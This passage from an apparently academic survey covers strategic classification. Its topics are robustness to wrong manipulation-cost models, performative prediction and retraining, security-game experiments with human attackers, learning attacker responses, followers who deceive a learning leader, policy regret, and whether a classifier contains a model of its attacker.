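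In their model, people pay to change their features, and a cost matrix determines how expensive each feature is to change. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld first ask what happens if the learner picks one matrix and gets it slightly wrong. Take any two different matrices and any share $\varepsilon$ up to one half. They prove that there is a population for which each matrix has a perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under the first matrix misjudges a share $\varepsilon$ of people under the second, and every classifier that is perfect under the second misjudges $1-\varepsilon$ under the first. (A misprint in the theorem names the second matrix twice, but the proof is clear.)

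The school that admits families by their books illustrates the proof. A place is worth 2 to a family, and the school wants families that started with at least 101 books. Suppose every unqualified family starts with 95 books and every qualified one with 105. If a book costs 0.05, a family will buy up to 39 more, and any cutoff from 135 to 144 separates the two groups perfectly. If a book costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49 more, and the cutoff has to be between 145 and 154. A school that sets its cutoff for a price of 0.05 when the true price is 0.04 admits everyone, and one that makes the opposite mistake admits no one. If nine families in ten are unqualified, the first school misclassifies 90 percent of all families and the second 10 percent.

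The second school's mistake also shows why assuming that manipulation is easy doesn't protect a learner. Some people who alter their features deserve to be accepted, and a classifier will reject them if it overestimates how much they will change those features.

This is a worst case, because the population in the proof is chosen after the two matrices are fixed. The closer the matrices are, the closer together the two groups must be. A real school's families would be spread out, and a cutoff of 140 chosen for the wrong price would wrongly admit only those with 91 to 100 books.

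Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyze a milder case, in which the two groups have bell-shaped distributions of the same width $\sigma$, and each center is a distance $m$ from the midpoint between them. If the learner misjudges how far people will move by $e$, its error rate rises by

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big) - \frac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\Big) + \Phi\Big(\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\Big)\Big]$$

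where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $m = 2\sigma$, misjudging the movement by half of $\sigma$ raises the error rate from 2.3 to 3.7 percent, which many learners could live with. Misjudging it by $2\sigma$ raises the error rate to 25 percent.

Large misjudgments of this kind are most likely for features that are easy to change. An error of 0.01 in the price of a book changes the number of books a family can afford by about ten when the price is 0.05, but hardly at all when it is 1. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld find that, with many features, even small errors in the cost matrix can push the excess error toward one half.

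Their remedy is to choose the classifier whose worst result over the whole set $\mathcal{C}$ of plausible costs is least bad:

$$\min_\beta\;\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;1 - y\,(\beta\cdot x + u_*\lVert\beta\rVert_{*,c})\big)\Big]$$

This is a hinge loss with one added term. $\beta$ is the vector of weights, and $u_*$ is the greatest cost-weighted distance a person would move to get accepted. The dual norm $\lVert\beta\rVert_{*,c}$ is the most that one unit of that distance can raise the score, so it is large if the classifier relies on features that are easy to change. The product $u_*\lVert\beta\rVert_{*,c}$ is the most that anyone can raise their score.

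Because the costs enter only through this product, finding the worst cost requires searching over only a single number, regardless of how many features there are. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty proportional to the same norm, which makes the problem convex. They prove that their algorithms converge to the minimax solution at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the number of steps $T$, so taking four times as many steps halves the guaranteed gap.

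The remedy limits the damage from a wrong guess but can't remove it. No cutoff correctly classifies families with 95 and 105 books at both prices. A school that considers both prices possible should choose a cutoff from 145 to 154, which misclassifies at most 10 percent of families. A school that can assign probabilities to the prices should choose the lower cutoff only if it is more than 90 percent sure that books cost 0.05. The guarantee holds only if the true cost is in the set of costs considered, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld leave open how quickly it weakens when the true cost is outside that set.

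### Costs that change, and rules that can't be learned

A classifier can also change the costs it is meant to anticipate. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of colleges that made test scores optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

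Their model has two rounds of admissions. In the first, the school knows the current costs and chooses a classifier. This choice also affects the next round's costs, in a way the school can't fully predict. It prepares for the worst costs in a set that depends on its choice. Once it knows the new costs, it chooses a second classifier.

Alhanouti and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants based on American data on SAT scores and extracurricular activities. A school that accounted for its classifier's effect on the later cost of manipulation made 26.8 errors per 100 applicants in the first round, compared with 25.9 for a school that didn't. In the second round it made 7.4 errors, compared with 23.7. Among the 200 applicants in the two rounds, an average of 15.7 were unqualified and manipulated their features, compared with 41.1 at the other school. The first school did better both because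 its first classifier raised the cost of later manipulation and because it predicted that cost. But the experimenters chose the equations that link the classifier to later costs, and the first school knew them. A real school would have to estimate that link from a few years of admissions.

Even knowing exactly how far people can move isn't always enough to learn a good rule. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a family of rules that is easy to learn if people don't move. Its VC dimension is 1, meaning that no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If everyone can move a short, known distance, the VC dimension becomes infinite, and no amount of data guarantees a good rule.

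A simplified version of their construction has one rule for each subset of the numbers 1 to 3. The rule for {1, 3} accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, where the decimals encode the subset. The rule for {1, 2} accepts only 1.110 and 2.110. No point belongs to two rules, so one accepted example identifies the rule. If everyone can move by up to 1/3, a person at 1⅓ can reach any point from 1 to 1⅔, so she is accepted if the subset contains 1, regardless of the exact decimals. Likewise, people at 2⅓ and 3⅓ are accepted if it contains 2 and 3 respectively. All eight patterns of acceptance are now possible, and learning what happens to one person reveals nothing about the other two. With $n$ numbers, there are $2^n$ patterns.

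No engineer would build a filter that hides a code in its decimal digits. Filmus and colleagues prove that learnability still holds if formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the classification rules and the attacker's possible moves. This covers linear classifiers and neural networks with common activation functions, so the result is more a warning about general theorems than about spam filters.

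### People who do not optimize

All these cost models assume that people respond optimally. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a tension between this precise account of individuals and its consequences for a whole population. In the school example, where the cutoff is 140 and each book costs 0.05, every family with 101 to 139 books buys exactly enough to reach 140, so no family is left in that range. If the school raises the cutoff by one, the families that started with 101 books stop buying. Real populations don't show such gaps or change so abruptly.

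*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proposes a model called noisy response, in which each person perceives the classifier with their own small random error and responds optimally to what they perceive. One qualified family may think the school's cutoff is 135 and buy too few books, while another thinks it is 150 and gives up. The paper proves that, for the same limit on people's spending, the best threshold is less strict than it would be if everyone responded perfectly. As the errors shrink, the model approaches the standard one. To use it, a learner has to estimate the size of the errors as well as the cost function.

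Random errors may cancel out across a population, but shared biases don't. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build a classifier around prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small probabilities. The formula for the last of these is

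$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, people treat a 5 percent chance as if it were about 13 percent, and an 80 percent chance as about 60 percent.

Such biases can make a classifier too strict or too lenient. Lv and colleagues weight losses at 2.25. If families felt the cost of books that strongly, they would buy at most 17 rather than 39, and a cutoff of 140 would shut out every qualified family with fewer than 123 books, a mistake Lv and colleagues call over-defense. Under-defense is the opposite mistake, when people who fear rejection change their features by more than the classifier allows for.

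On a spam data set, a classifier trained for rational senders was 83.9 percent accurate against simulated rational senders and 78.4 percent against biased ones. A classifier trained for biased senders was 82.9 percent accurate against the rational senders and 89.3 percent against the biased ones. Expecting bias therefore lost 1 percentage point if the senders were rational and gained 11 if they were biased. But the simulated senders had the kinds of bias that the second classifier expected, so the 11-point gain measures the value of a correct psychological model. The simulation does not show whether professional spammers have these biases.

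### Guards, gates and human attackers

Two experiments on security games tested models of this kind against real people. Players acted as attackers and chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. For each gate, they saw the reward for attacking it if it was unguarded, the penalty if it was guarded, and the probability that it was guarded. The researchers compared methods of choosing those probabilities by how well the defender did on average.

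Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, began with the leading method of the time, BRQR. It assumes that people follow quantal response, a model in which they choose better options more often but not always. If the attacker's expected value at gate $t$ is $U_t$, he attacks it with probability

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda U_t}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_s}}$$

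The parameter $\lambda$ measures how rational the attacker is. At $\lambda = 0$ he picks gates at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches a perfect best response. At $\lambda = 0.76$, the value earlier experiments had suggested, he picks a gate worth 2 over a gate worth 1 about 68 percent of the time. BRQR computes the defender's best guard probabilities against such an attacker.

Pita and colleagues proposed a method called MATCH, in which the defender assumes the attacker will choose his best gate but limits the damage if he chooses another. The method doesn't predict how often people make each mistake. For every other gate, the defender's loss from the switch may be at most $\beta$ times the attacker's loss. With $\beta = 1$, if the attacker would give up half a point by choosing the wrong gate, the defender may lose at most half a point. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the same worst-case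 guarantee as the minimax strategy, and a very large $\beta$ gives the ordinary Stackelberg solution.

In 100 new sets of rewards and penalties, MATCH beat BRQR significantly in 42 and lost in 6. Quantal response's predictions of the players' choices also failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100 cases. Pita and colleagues then re-estimated $\lambda$ for 15 of the cases that MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned in one game was of little use in another. Even when BRQR used the new values, MATCH won 8 of the 15 cases and lost none.

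A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed the result with a better model of the players. They kept the random choice but replaced the expected value with a simple weighted sum:

$$\hat U_t = w_1 x_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the probability of a guard, $R_t$ the reward and $P_t$ the penalty. From ten games played by 33 people, Nguyen and colleagues estimated their weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, respectively. The modelled attacker adds the three weighted terms for each gate instead of multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities, as a rational attacker would.

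The two models can give very different predictions. Suppose one gate has a reward of 9 and a guard half the time, another has a reward of 3 and a guard 30 percent of the time, and both have a penalty of −1. The expected values are 4 and 1.8, so with $\lambda = 0.76$, quantal response predicts that 84 percent of people will attack the first gate. The weighted sum predicts only 56 percent, because the higher chance of meeting a guard puts people off. In a test on 100 sets of payoffs, the weighted sum fitted the players' choices in 51 percent of cases and quantal response in 8 percent.

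Nguyen and colleagues called the resulting defense SU-BRQR and tested it with 547 people who played 11,102 games. The table includes the earlier result for comparison and counts only statistically significant wins. Each later row covers 22 sets of payoffs, which the researchers chose partly because the competing methods recommended different guard probabilities for them.

| Behavioral model and players | Model ahead | Level | MATCH ahead |
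|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, online workers (Pita and colleagues) | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| SU-BRQR, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SU-BRQR, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| SU-BRQR against an improved MATCH, online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, and SU-BRQR had a smaller advantage against them, perhaps partly because it still used weights from the workers. But the experts were still far from perfectly rational. A defense designed for perfectly rational attackers did worse than SU-BRQR in all 22 cases, and significantly worse in 19.

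The last row of the table best explains the reversal. MATCH nearly caught up with SU-BRQR when it measured the attacker's loss with the new weighted sum and used the new model to choose $\beta$. Much of SU-BRQR's original lead therefore came from a more accurate description of people, which a robust method could also use. A margin for error did better than a poor behavioral model but worse than a good one, at least with a few hundred observed choices from similar games.

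Neither experiment tested a defender that ignores the attacker's goals. MATCH needs the attacker's payoffs to calculate how much he would lose by each mistake, and the defender knew those payoffs exactly because the experimenters had set them. MATCH works without a theory of how people fall short of their goals. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how to allow for irrational attackers, but they offer little guidance on what to do when the payoffs are unknown.

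The games resemble classification in that the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker responds, much as a spammer responds to a filter that randomly checks either links or attachments. But a spammer chooses among an enormous number of possible messages instead of eight gates, and the filter also has to let legitimate mail through. He isn't shown the probability that each message will be blocked, so he has to find out by sending mail, and he can send a lot of it. After testing a thousand messages, he has less need for rules of thumb than a player looking at a new set of gates, so his behavior may be closer to a best response than the players' was.

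Nguyen and colleagues' method of obtaining weights carries over more easily than the weights themselves. They didn't ask why players avoided guarded gates, which may have been because the players feared the penalty or were bad at multiplying. When the game grew to 24 targets, the researchers refitted the weights to 388 choices from the new game, and SU-BRQR's record against MATCH improved from 8 wins and 3 losses to 11 wins and 1 loss.

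## Learning how attackers respond without knowing what they want

Nguyen and colleagues' method needed each gate's reward and penalty, but a mail provider doesn't know the equivalent values for spammers. It can, however, see how spam changes when it changes the filter. That may be enough, because an attacker's goals affect which filter is best only through his responses.

### Same responses, same classifier

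If $\mathcal{D}$ is the response map and $\ell$ is the learner's loss on an input $x$ of true class $y$, a learner that commits first wants

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

The attacker's payoffs don't appear in this formula. They help determine $\mathcal{D}$, but a learner that knows $\mathcal{D}$ doesn't need them. If two attackers have the same response map, every classifier has the same expected loss against both, so the same classifier is best against both.

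Suppose two spammers start with the same advertisement. One sells pills, gains 20 from each delivery and loses 1 for each word he adds. The other steals card numbers, gains 2,000 and loses 100 per word. Both will disguise the message if that takes fewer than 20 added words, and both will pick the same words. The learner might choose a stricter filter against the thief because theft does more harm, but that choice depends on the learner's goals rather than the thief's.

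The two attackers must respond the same way to every filter the learner might install. The spammer in the previous section who misjudged his chances of delivery behaved like the other two only until the filter changed.

Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) note in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* that their results need only the best-response function of each type of attacker. The leader in their game might be a wildlife park's security team that uses motion-sensor data to predict what type of intruder is coming. The team knows how each type responds to patrols, but has to learn which sensor readings go with which type. They show that the team can sometimes learn to patrol optimally even if no method could learn to predict the type reliably, because confusing two types of poacher does no harm when the same patrol works best against both.

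### What retraining finds

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a general theory built around the response map, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), another survey, explains that the theory assumes people's responses change smoothly with the classifier, whereas most models of strategic behavior give people utility functions.

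The theory distinguishes two goals. An optimal classifier is the $\theta^*$ defined above. A stable classifier $\theta_S$ is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best one for the data it brings in:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

In the reviewer game of the first section, running the filter alone is stable, because adding reviewers would only lower the learner's payoff against the spam that arrives. Using reviewers every day raises the learner's payoff from 1 to 2 but isn't stable, because once the spam stops, the learner would do better without reviewers.

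The problem can exist even when predictions are accurate. For example, a learner that runs only the filter and predicts spam every day is right every day. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor's stated probabilities can match the outcomes it brings about even when its loss is as high as possible.

Retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to changes in the classifier. Let $\varepsilon$ be the farthest the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Let $\mu$ be the least curvature of the loss in the parameters, and let $b$ be the most the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. If $\varepsilon < \mu/b$, each retraining changes the classifier by less than the one before, and the process settles on a stable classifier.

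That classifier can be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this with an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. The learner chooses a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the data consist of one number $z = 0.8\,\theta$, and the loss is $\frac12\theta^2 - \theta z$. A learner that retrains treats $z$ as fixed and sets $\theta$ equal to it, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8 and $\theta$ shrinks toward 0. But substituting $0.8\,\theta$ for $z$ turns the loss into $-0.3\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. Here $\mu$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, so the condition for convergence holds. Miller and colleagues also prove that if $\varepsilon$ is at most half of $\mu/b$, and the response map meets one further condition, the true loss is convex, so a learner can reach the optimum by small improvements.

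The one-point game from the section on Stackelberg models shows retraining both succeeding and failing. The true value is 1, the attacker wants a prediction of 0, and he submits $\hat{x} = \gamma/(\gamma + w^2)$ in response to the weight $w$. A learner that retrains picks the weight that would have made its last prediction correct, which is

$$w_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{\hat{x}} = 1 + \frac{w^2}{\gamma}$$

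| Deployment | Weight, $\gamma=4$ | Prediction | Weight, $\gamma=1$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Second | 1.25 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Third | 1.39 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.19 |
| Fourth | 1.48 | 0.96 | 26 | 0.04 |

With $\gamma = 4$, the weight slowly approaches 2, which gives a correct prediction. After 100 retrainings it is still only about 1.96. Retraining converges much faster when manipulation is harder. With $\gamma = 16$, three retrainings bring the weight within 0.001 of its final value, about 1.07.

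With $\gamma = 1$, no weight gives a prediction above 0.5, so the first weight was already the best. But the learner sees the attacker submit 0.5 and concludes that a weight of 2 would have been right. The attacker responds to the new weight by submitting 0.2, and the learner raises the weight again. The learner never stops changing the weight, because no stable weight exists when $\gamma$ is below 4.

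### Learning the responses by experiment

Miller and colleagues propose that the learner first estimate the response map and then choose the best classifier as if the estimate were exact. Suppose the learner in the game with $\gamma = 1$ tries a weight of 0. The attacker gains nothing by altering his data, so he submits 1. At a weight of 1 he submits 0.5. The straight line through these responses is $1 - 0.5w$, so the learner expects its prediction to be $w(1 - 0.5w)$. This is highest at $w = 1$, so the learner keeps that weight. With these two observations, the learner avoids the mistake it would make by retraining, without estimating the attacker's target or his penalty for altering data.

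A learner can also search for a good classifier without estimating the map. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner deploys a linear classifier, and then one sender arrives. Only spammers alter their features in response. The learner sees the submitted features and then the true label, but never a spammer's original features or manipulation costs, which may differ between spammers.

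Before each message, the learner shifts its weights by a small distance $\delta$ in a random direction $S$. If the message turns out to be spam and the loss is $c$, the learner's estimate of the slope is

$$g = \frac{d}{\delta}\,c\,S$$

where $d$ is the number of features. A single estimate is very noisy, but the errors cancel on average. With one weight, for instance, the learner moves it up or down by $\delta$ at random, and the average of the two possible estimates is the slope of the line between the two losses. The learner then takes a small step downhill. For legitimate mail it can calculate the slope directly, because those senders would have sent the same message to any filter.

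Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret. This is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed classifier, where each sender responds to that classifier instead:

$$\sum_{t=1}^n c\big(\hat{x}_t(\beta_t),\,y_t,\,\beta_t\big) \;-\; \min_\beta\, \sum_{t=1}^n c\big(\hat{x}_t(\beta),\,y_t,\,\beta\big)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the classifier in round $t$ and $\hat{x}_t(\beta)$ is what sender $t$ would submit to $\beta$. If a constant share of senders are spammers, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{d}\,n^{3/4}$, so halving the guaranteed average excess loss takes 16 times as many messages. With no spammers, regret grows only as $\sqrt{n}$.

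The algorithm doesn't use the spammers' goals, but its proof assumes that each spammer maximizes his score minus a manipulation cost, and that this cost rises faster than in proportion to the distance he moves. The learner's loss is then convex in the weights, so small steps downhill lead to the best classifier. If the cost were only proportional to distance, some classifiers would leave the spammer without a best response, because moving farther would always raise his score by more than it raised his cost.

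### Responses to classifiers nobody has tried

A learner has to deploy a classifier to see how attackers respond to it, so a regulator with only one try can't experiment. Experimenting can also increase the error. In the game with $\gamma = 1$, trying a weight of 0 meant predicting 0 when the true value was 1, which raised the squared error from 0.25 to 1. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a learner can use a classifier's own data to check whether it is stable, but has to compare it with all the others to confirm that it is optimal.

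Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues warn in *Three Strategies to Success* that some algorithms for learning a security defense by trial and error may use very poor defenses along the way, with potentially catastrophic losses. Learning from past data avoids these experiments, but if rangers have only ever used poor patrols, a model fitted to their records may predict poachers' responses to similar patrols well without showing which patrol would be best.

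The straight line in the one-point game shows how such predictions go wrong. It fits the responses at weights 0 and 1 exactly, but predicts submissions of 0 at weight 2 and −0.5 at weight 3, where the attacker actually submits 0.2 and 0.1. A learner given the attacker's desired prediction of 0 and the form of his cost could have calculated $\gamma = 1$ from the single response at weight 1, then predicted his response to any weight.

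Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for attackers who choose among $n$ targets with some randomness. Each target $t$ has a utility $u_t$ that depends on the probability $p_t$ that the defender guards it, and the attacker picks targets by the quantal response rule from the gate experiments. The attack probabilities $q_t$ then satisfy

$$\ln\frac{q_t}{q_n} = u_t(p_t) - u_n(p_n)$$

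If each utility is a straight line, it has a slope and a starting level. Only differences between utilities matter, so the defender can set one starting level to zero, which leaves $2n-1$ unknowns for $n$ gates. The attackers' response to each defense gives $n-1$ equations. With eight gates, there are 15 unknowns, and two defenses give only 14 equations. Three sufficiently different defenses give 21, so the defender can predict the response to any defense after observing enough attacks under each of the three.

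This ability to generalize comes from assuming that the utilities are straight lines. The utilities only have to reproduce how often people attack each target, and needn't describe what anyone wants. Without that assumption, the defender needs far more data. If a utility can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1, the theorem requires 241 defenses for an accuracy of 0.1. Those defenses must also guard certain targets with exactly equal probability, which historical records are unlikely to satisfy. A correct account of the attacker's goals helps by ruling out most response maps before the learner has seen any data, though a wrong account may rule out the true map.

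### Attackers who respond falsely

All these methods assume that an attacker's response today shows how he will respond to the same classifier later. But an attacker who knows that the learner uses his responses may have reason to make them misleading.

In the two-terminal game from the section on the order of play, the best defense guards terminal A two thirds of the time, because the attacker gains 2 there and 1 at terminal B. A defender who doesn't know these gains can find the split by watching where the attacker strikes. If the defender guards A half the time, he attacks A, so A needs more protection. If the defender then guards A three quarters of the time, he attacks B, so A needs less. Each attack halves the range that could contain the best split. For games with $n$ targets, *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a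 search that needs a number of observed attacks roughly proportional to $n$, compared with $n^3$ for the best earlier method.

Now suppose the attacker thinks ahead. When the defender guards A half the time, he attacks B, where he expects to gain 0.5 instead of 1. The defender concludes that A needs guarding at most half the time and never tries guarding it more often. The attacker then attacks A in every later round and gains at least 1 each time, while an honest attacker's gain would have fallen toward 2/3. He recovers the 0.5 he gave up by attacking B in the very next round.

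In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) work out how far such deception can go. Their follower always responds to the leader's commitments as if he had different payoffs. They prove that he can make the leader settle on any combination of commitment and response that gives the leader at least what its minimax strategy guarantees. He can't push the leader below that. They show that he can compute the best false payoffs in polynomial time.

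In the reviewer game, that guarantee is 1, so a spammer can make the learner run the filter alone while he sends spam. He does this by acting as if he would send spam no matter what. When the learner tries reviewers for a week, he keeps sending and loses 1 a day. The learner concludes that reviewers don't deter him and drops them, after which he earns 1 a day. If he had responded honestly, the learner would have used reviewers on just over half of all days, and he would have earned nothing. Only a patient spammer might use this strategy, because one who cares only about today would never send spam to reviewers at a loss.

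The spammer's bluff is a strong reason to learn the attacker's goals. Given his payoffs, a learner could calculate that he was losing money and keep the reviewers until he gave up. A learner that only records responses can't distinguish him from a spammer who profits even on reviewed days.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues propose that the learner react slowly, so that an attacker who lies loses something now and benefits only much later. The learner doesn't need to detect the lies. Suppose a point tomorrow is worth only 0.95 of a point today to the spammer. He then loses about 6.0 points in today's terms by bluffing for a week, and his later gains are worth about 14.0. If the learner runs the filter alone for 17 more days before acting on what it saw, those gains are worth only about 5.8, which is less than he loses by bluffing. The learner loses about 25 points by waiting, because it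 gets 1 a day instead of nearly 2.5.

In general, let $\delta$ be the value today of a point in the next round, and suppose no round is worth more than 1 to the attacker. If the learner ignores each response for $D$ rounds, the most he can gain by lying is

$$\frac{\delta^D}{1-\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, a delay of 149 rounds brings this below 0.01. His responses are then close to honest, and the learner needs only a method that tolerates small errors. For strategic classification, the resulting regret still grows as the three-quarter power of the number of rounds, but it is multiplied by the fourth root of $1/(1-\delta)$, about 2 here.

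This result requires the learner to know how impatient the attacker is, but not what he wants. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues remove that requirement for security games and for a seller setting prices. Patient attackers are a larger problem. If a point next year is worth about 0.69 today ($\delta = 0.999$ per day), pushing the limit below 0.01 takes a delay of more than 31 years. A large mail provider may be safer than this suggests, because a spammer who sends a tiny share of the spam it receives can hardly change the filter by lying and has little reason to try.

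### What a regret guarantee promises

Dong and colleagues' guarantee allows each spammer to respond to the current classifier, but it assumes that earlier classifiers don't affect the order in which senders arrive or what each sender wants. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar assumption in basic performative prediction, where people respond to each classifier as if it were the first.

Ordinary regret is even less informative. It compares the learner's loss with the loss another classifier would have had on the same inputs. In the one-point game with $\gamma = 1$, a learner that keeps the best weight, 1, has a squared error of 0.25 in every round. A weight of 2 would have had no error on those inputs, so the learner's ordinary regret keeps growing. But switching to 2 would have raised its error to 0.36 once the attacker responded. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes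 that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret to account for how the adversary would have reacted to different actions. Policy regret compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by taking one action throughout, with the adversary reacting to that whole history. The paper proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary. Suppose a learner chooses between two filters and picks filter A on the first day with probability one half. A spammer sends undetectable spam forever if the first filter is A, and never sends any otherwise. With probability one half, the learner loses 1 every day, whatever it does later, while a learner that always used filter B would lose nothing. The ordinary regret is zero, because on any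 given day both filters do equally badly. If the learner always starts with the same filter, the spammer can punish that one.

Arora and colleagues get a positive result for adversaries with short memories. Suppose the adversary's reaction depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. The learner then divides the $T$ rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds, keeps the same action throughout each batch, and learns only from the batch's average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary is reacting as if the learner had always played that action. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

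$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

With a million rounds, batches of 100, $m = 1$ and $R(J) = \sqrt{J}$, the bound is 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The learner doesn't need to know $m$ to run the algorithm, but the bound grows with $m$. The guarantee is therefore weak against a spammer who still acts on what he learned from filters the provider retired years ago.

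## What counts as a model of the attacker, and where it sits

A bank's engineers may spend months studying what fraudsters want and then deploy a filter that contains only a list of weights. Whether that filter has a model of the attacker depends on what a model must represent and where one looks for it. These are separate questions, each with its own scale.

Models of the attacker differ in how much information they contain. The least informative is a set of possible attacks, such as every message with up to 20 added words. A response map contains more, because it gives the attacks that will follow each filter. A model of the attacker's goals and beliefs contains the most. Combined with his costs, these goals and beliefs explain his responses, and a defender can use them to predict how he would respond to a filter nobody has tried.

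The places where a model of the attacker can sit form a scale. At one end, the model is in the designer's assumptions, which may leave only a number in the finished system. It may instead sit in the training procedure, which simulates attackers while it fits the classifier and has no role afterward. Next on the scale, the deployed weights may encode something about attackers. At the other end, the running system may work out what an attacker would do for each input.

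Several systems from earlier sections show that the two scales vary independently.

| System | Content | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer schedule with 51 percent typed in | Attacker's payoffs | Designer's assumptions |
| Filter trained against the worst word deletions | Set of attacks | Training procedure |
| Randomized smoothing | Set of attacks, limited by distance | Computation for each input |
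| Weight chosen from a line fitted to past responses | Response map | Training procedure |
| Stackelberg prediction game | Attacker's goals and costs | Training procedure |
| The 2004 spam filter | Attacker's goals, costs and beliefs | Computation for each input |

The table has no entry for deployed weights. The designers of these systems wrote down their models of the attacker, so anyone can see where those models are. A network that learned about attackers on its own would store what it learned in its weights, and finding it there would take separate experiments.

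### Changing only the goals

To test whether a running classifier uses the attacker's goals, one can give it the same message twice, changing only those goals in between and not retraining it. If its answer can change, it uses them.

A classifier can respond to a change in the attacker's goals only if the change alters information the classifier uses. The tester therefore edits whatever the classifier uses as information about those goals, such as a stored payoff or a sentence about the sender's purpose. A classifier that has no such information to edit fails the test.

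The filter that Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004 counts as having a model of the attacker, because it solves the spammer's problem each time it classifies a message. In the running example, a delivery is worth 20 to the spammer, and the filter blocks the disguised message $x'$ but delivers the original $x$. If a delivery is worth only 0.5, adding even one word costs more than the spammer would gain, so the filter predicts that he will send $x$ unaltered. It compares the probability of $x$ among spam, 0.050, with its probability among innocent mail, 0.0025, and blocks it. For $x'$ it compares 0.0045 with 0.010 and delivers the message. Both decisions reverse, although the filter still uses the word probabilities it learned in training.

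Some changes in goals make no difference. If the spammer's gain and his cost per word both double, his best disguises stay the same, and so do the filter's answers.

An engineer could replace the filter's calculation with a table that lists the spammer's disguise for every message. The new filter would give the same answers, but the table doesn't record why the spammer chooses each disguise, so a change in his gain would have no effect on the filter until someone rebuilt the table.

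The 2004 filter counts as having a model of the attacker only because a person can edit its figure for the spammer's profits. The filter doesn't update that figure when a real spammer's profits fall. A system that estimated those profits from incoming traffic would be a clearer case, since new evidence would change its output without anyone's help.

A Stackelberg classifier fails the test. In the one-point game, the learner chose a weight of 2 because the attacker wanted a prediction of 0 and the penalty for manipulation, $\gamma$, was 4. If the attacker later wants a prediction of 2, the classifier still doubles whatever number he submits. No one could work out his goal from the weight either, because a weight of 2 is also the best choice against an attacker who wants 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 2, and for a learner that faces no attacker and is predicting a true value of 2.

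### Attackers simulated during training

A more elaborate simulation doesn't change this result if it runs only during training. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) presents a retraining method called RAD. It trains a classifier on ordinary data, then computes how an attacker would alter each malicious example to evade that classifier. It adds the altered examples to the training data, labels them malicious, and trains again. It repeats this until the simulated attacker produces nothing new, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the paper's experiments. The final classifier is an ordinary one that doesn't include the simulated attacker.

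Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious example as the message its sender would most like to send. One of their attackers looks for the smallest change that gets this message past the classifier, and gives up if that change exceeds a set limit. Another also gains from making the message look more innocent than it needs to.

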